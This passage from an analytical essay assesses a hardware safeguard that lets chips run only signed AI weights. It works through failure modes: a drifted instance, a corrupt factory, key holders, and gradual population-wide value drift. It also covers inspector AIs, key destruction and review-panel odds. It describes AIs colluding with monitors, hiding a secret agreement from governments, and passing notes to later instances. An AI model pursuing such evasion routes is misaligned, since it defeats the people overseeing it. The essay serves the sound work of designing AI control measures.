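The weak point in the conclusion is the word "enough." If it means "enough to succeed," the conclusion is true of any safeguard and so not very informative. A constitution also fails if enough voters, judges and soldiers want to be rid of it, yet some constitutions have lasted for centuries. A more useful assessment would identify which members would have to want the change, how many, for how long, and whether the others would notice.

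AIs may have more trouble than humans preventing a revolt. People who privately want a revolution often do nothing because they don't know how many others agree. Bostrom and Shulman note that copying an AI can produce a whole population with identical motives, and that its makers can collect a lot of data on how its members behave. If one member wanted to remove the guard, it might correctly guess that millions of others did too.

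### From one instance to the whole population

How well the safeguard works depends on who has changed. The five conditions were that every capable machine checks the weights, nobody can skip the check, the key is used to sign only the weights it should, the hardware is as designed, and the weights that run remain the ones that were signed.

| Who deviates | Which conditions still protect? | How far the change can go |
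|---|---|---|
| One drifted instance | All five | Usually no further than that instance |
| A group that controls one factory | All five on other factories' chips | As far as the altered chips |
| The key holders | None, because the others spread whatever the key signs | Every machine that accepts the key |
| The whole population, including the master weights | None, because no condition visibly fails | The next approved version |

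#### One drifted instance

Suppose an instance that runs a warehouse learns over several months to ignore safety limits. If the learning altered its weights, hardware that enforced condition 5 would halt the instance. If the learning changed only its stored memories, the weights would pass the check, but a reset would clear the memories. To spread altered weights, the instance would need a machine that skipped the check or a key holder willing to sign them, and the other conditions would rule out both.

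Biologists often describe cancer in similar terms. A cancer cell regains the freedom to divide that its single-celled ancestors had, but to the rest of the body it is a disease. An AI that escaped the control of a larger system might likewise see this as independence, while the system saw it as a fault. The guard blocks the copying whichever view is right, but it does not stop a change that can pass between individuals. The Tasmanian devils' tumor spreads this way, and so could a note that later instances read and follow.

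#### One factory

Suppose a factory makes 5% of the civilization's chips, and its managers secretly remove the signature check from every chip it makes. Condition 4 fails on those chips, and conditions 1 and 2 fail with it. An altered AI could then multiply until it filled those chips, but the other 95% still wouldn't run it.

The managers would also have trouble hiding so many altered chips. If inspectors could recognize the alteration, sampling one chip in 1,000 would probably expose the managers once they had altered a few thousand. They would therefore have to choose between running few copies and probably getting caught. This is a strong reason to have many factories under different control.

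A small factory can still be dangerous, for example if it makes the sealed modules that hold the signing key or the chips that control equipment in other factories. A hidden flaw in the modules could leak the key and break condition 3 everywhere, while one in the control chips could spread to new chips that the managers never handled. Inspectors should therefore care about what a factory makes at least as much as how many chips it produces.

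#### The key holders

If enough key holders decide to sign an altered AI, the other four conditions help it spread, as they would if someone slipped an altered file into the release queue. These conditions also keep out unsigned alternatives.

The change could also be very fast. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a digital mind can be deleted and immediately replaced by a copy of the newest version, and that economic pressure may make this common. A whole population of AIs could be replaced in a day, while a human institution usually has years to notice that its new recruits differ from the old ones.

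Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved states of a digital mind observe the effects of a later modification and then approve or veto it. For example, the holder of copy authority could run a new version on 1% of machines for a month, and the chips could block wider installation unless the saved version added a second signature. This takes some power away from the key holders, but somebody still has to start the saved version and tell it what has happened since it was saved.

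#### The whole population

The last case needs no plot. Suppose instances of each version review the next one and approve it if the two disagree on no more than 1% of test cases. Each new version actually disagrees with the one before on only 0.5%, so it passes easily. If no change reverses an earlier one, version 100 disagrees with the original on

$$100 \times 0.5\% = 50\%$$

of the cases. The key holders signed every version after an honest review.

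The guard does not stop this change, because nothing looks like a violation. Condition 3 requires that the key be used to sign only what it should, but the reviewers decide what that is, and their standards have changed along with the master weights. A member who still held the original values would see that condition 3 had failed, but by then there might be no such member with any say. The change is therefore signed, and the hardware enforces it like any other update.

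The reviewers could instead compare each version with the original and reject any that differed on more than 5% of cases. In this example, version 10 would be the last to pass. That would stop the drift, but it would also stop any improvement that exceeded the limit. The test cases would gradually become less relevant, since the original reviewers could not have written questions about inventions from a thousand years later.

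Asking the original AI directly has a related problem, because someone has to summarize the modern world for it. Finnveden and colleagues note that a summary with gaps can easily make a good decision sound terrible. To avoid vetoing sensible changes, the original would need either a strict definition of a faithful summary or a very high bar for concluding that its successor had gone wrong. With a bar that high, it would miss some bad changes.

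It is also unclear whether every such change is bad. Finnveden and colleagues separate changes that almost everyone would want to avoid from changes that come from reflection and learning, which they hope many would welcome. They find it plausible that a good institution would be stable except for a few approved sources of change, such as voting. A record of valid signatures would look the same whether a change was welcome or not.

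### Two scenarios in which the checks succeed

AI 2027, a fictional scenario, includes an extreme example of an approved change. An American company uses older AIs to monitor its newest, Agent-5. Two of the monitors are obsolete, a third is colluding with Agent-5, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system. Later, Agent-5 and a Chinese AI propose to end an arms race by replacing themselves with a single successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both countries. They design the successor and its hardware together. The United States replaces the old AI on all its chips as agreed, under international monitoring, but the successor has inherited the distorted values of both its designers.

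*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a later variation, describes almost exactly the hardware that copy authority requires. Three AIs design "treaty-compliant" chips that can run only the approved AI, again called Consensus-1. Making enough of them takes nearly a year. Until they arrive, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and station inspectors at the remaining sites. Most people believe the new AI will enforce an arms control treaty. The three AIs have also tried to build in a secret agreement to divide outer space among themselves. Only a few people in the US government know about this agreement.

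These stories are not evidence of how likely such an outcome is, but they show how exclusive hardware could make a bad approval worse. Once most of the world's chips could run only Consensus-1, people who discovered the secret agreement would have little hardware on which to run anything else. The designers in the later story are not sure that the agreement will hold, because they too find it difficult to make an AI with exactly the intended goals.

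### Separated powers

A civilization could divide the work so that no single group controls everything. One body might design the chips, a second make them, a third inspect them and a fourth hold the key. Changing the master weights would require all four to agree. Bostrom and Shulman similarly say that autonomous AI security and military forces could be acceptable only if several parts of society supervised them jointly.

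If each body has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all four are is only 0.01%. But the chance that at least one is corrupt is

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%,$$

and a single corrupt body could block an urgent repair. The civilization could let three of the four overrule the other, at the price of making a bad change easier.

If instances of the same master weights staffed all four bodies, the 10% risks would not be independent, for the same reason that seven copies make poor key holders. Giving the bodies different values would make them more independent, but Finnveden and colleagues warn that parts of an institution with slightly different values might end up in conflict. For complex goals, they tentatively prefer a central interpretation that everyone follows, backed by several sources to avoid a single point of failure. A holder of copy authority that wanted the bodies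 to check one another would have to accept some of that conflict.

### Inspectors with a different design

Inspectors could run on different weights, trained by other people on other data. They would then be independent checkers, which comparisons of compilers and chips also need. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital inspector that could examine everything on a private computer, report whether it found a crime, and then discard its memory of the visit. Its source code could be public so that anyone could see how it worked.

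They also discuss how two parties that distrust each other could agree on an AI to enforce a treaty. The parties could build it together, but this fails if one can hide a flaw from the other. Or the less skilled party could design it and the more skilled one inspect it, which makes a hidden flaw less likely. This works only if the less skilled party can design a good enough AI.

The same trade-off affects inspectors of an AI civilization. A simple inspector is easier to trust but may not understand a much more capable AI. Finnveden and colleagues accept that, for this reason, their institution might have to prohibit all AIs superior to its own.

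Many weaker inspectors could work together, but cooperation has costs. *"Redundant" AI alignment* models AIs that join forces to restrain one that has gone wrong. If $M$ equally capable AIs cooperate, each with capability $X$, their combined effectiveness in the model is

$$M^{-c}\,(MX) = M^{1-c}X,$$

where $c$ measures the cost of collaborating. With $c = 0$, ten inspectors can match an AI ten times as capable as any one of them. With $c = 0.5$ it takes 100, and with $c = 0.9$ it takes ten billion. When $c$ is 1 or more, extra inspectors never help. AIs that communicate well may have a low $c$, but nobody knows what it would be for inspectors that their designers deliberately made different from one another.

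An AI inspector may also side with the AIs it inspects, even if its design is different from theirs. In AI 2027, the Chinese AI has somewhat different goals from Agent-5 and recognizes what Agent-5 is doing, but it makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of exposing it. An inspector is useful only if it would lose more by colluding than by reporting what it finds.

The civilization would also need to approve, sign and protect a second set of master weights for the inspectors. The inspectors could drift too, so the original AIs would presumably have to inspect them in return. Mutual inspection makes a secret change harder, since both populations would have to accept it, but it abandons the simple rule that machines run only one approved AI.

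### The time it takes to build a chip factory

Members who want chips without the check need a factory to make them. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC took about three and a half years to get its first Arizona factory from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production in late 2024. Such a project requires a large site, a lot of power and specialized machines from few suppliers, so inspectors would have a good chance of noticing it.

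An altered file can spread in minutes, but a new supply of chips takes long enough to make that others can object. This delay is probably the best protection against a sudden change of mind. It does little against a slow change that everyone has accepted, because nobody will object.

The delay also works against the defenders. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, If Anyone Builds It's explanation of part of a proposed AI treaty, cites an estimate that new chips suitable for secure monitoring might take four years. It suggests that modifying existing chips could take one to two years if authorities already track them. If someone found a flaw in every chip's signature check, the civilization would remain vulnerable for about that long.

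AIs may shorten the delay considerably. AI 2027 describes a robot economy that could double in size in about a year without human labor. Its AIs also experience a century of thought in six months. At that rate, three and a half years would feel like 700 to them, so inspectors would have far more time to study the construction site and everyone would have far more time to change their minds. Limiting the number of factories would preserve the delay, but the civilization would have fewer chips and fewer alternatives if one factory became corrupt.

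### Destroying the signing key

The key holders could prevent any further change to the master weights by destroying the signing key. Existing chips would still accept the approved version, since checking its signature requires only the public key, but nobody could approve a new one. This would end the gradual drift from version to version.

If the key exists only as seven shares, any five of which can recover it, three holders can make it unrecoverable by destroying their shares, because the remaining four reveal nothing about the key. Observers can watch them do it, but they can't confirm that nobody secretly copied the key beforehand.

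The drawback is that if the master weights turned out to have a dangerous flaw, nobody could sign a corrected version, and every chip would go on accepting the flawed one. Expiring licenses would also be a problem, because someone has to sign the renewals. The civilization could keep a separate key for licenses, but its holders could then shut down every machine by refusing to renew. And if somebody eventually broke the signature scheme, they could approve new weights while the rightful holders could not.

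Formation Research, a group that studies how to avoid harmful lock-in, worries about permanence. It accepts that digital minds could keep a society in the same state indefinitely, so it considers ways to disrupt them, such as adding random noise to an AI's weights or building in regular restarts. The noise would violate condition 5, so a chip that enforced copy authority would block it. Restarts would be compatible with signed weights, but Formation Research notes that they fail if the AI can modify its own architecture.

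Destroying the key also restricts only the chips that contain the matching public key. A population that wants a new master can generate another key pair, design a chip that trusts it, and sign whatever weights it likes. The old chips would not run these weights, but their share of computing capacity would soon shrink. If total capacity doubles every year and all the new chips use the new key, the old chips provide half of it after one year, an eighth after three, and less than 1% after seven.

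Instances of the frozen master weights might refuse to build such chips. Their refusal would be excellent protection, but it would come from their values, not from the missing key. Even with fixed weights, their memories, instructions and circumstances could change, and a civilization that had run the same AI for a thousand years might find reasons to replace it that its designers never considered. Destroying the key therefore delays its replacement for as long as it takes to design a chip, build a factory and outgrow the old machines. That delay could be very valuable during a dangerous decade, but it does not guarantee permanent protection.

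### Is the guard circular?

All these replies leave AIs in charge of the safeguard. A critic could object that this is circular, since reliable AIs don't need a safeguard and unreliable ones won't run it properly.

This argument assumes that reliability is all or nothing. In a real population, some AIs would be reliable and others would not, and the guard raises the number of unreliable ones needed to do harm. Without the guard, a single instance can start a new lineage by altering and copying itself, but with it that instance also needs a factory or several key holders to help, or a great many inspectors to miss what it did.

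Suppose seven randomly chosen instances must review each new version, and five must approve it. The table shows how often at least five of the seven would be unreliable.

| Unreliable share of the population | Chance that at least five of seven reviewers are unreliable |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2 in a billion |
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 80% | 85% |

In a population of a million, a 1% share is 10,000 unreliable instances. That is far too many if any one of them can start an outbreak, but the review panel would almost never let a bad version through. With the panel, only a comfortable majority of the population must be reliable, rather than practically all of it. If more than about three quarters are unreliable, however, the panel is more likely to fail than a single randomly chosen instance.

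The civilization could improve these odds by choosing the reviewers carefully. If AIs drift as they gain experience, recently reset instances should be more reliable than the rest, so Finnveden and colleagues would give them more control. Banks similarly require two employees to open a vault because two are less likely to steal together than one is alone.

The circularity objection holds if the master weights themselves are flawed. Every instance then has the flaw, including those just reset, so the unreliable share is 100% and the panel fails every time. Adding more reviewers from the same population would not help. At least three of the seven reviewers would have to be people, or AIs with different master weights, who did not share the flaw and were willing to refuse.
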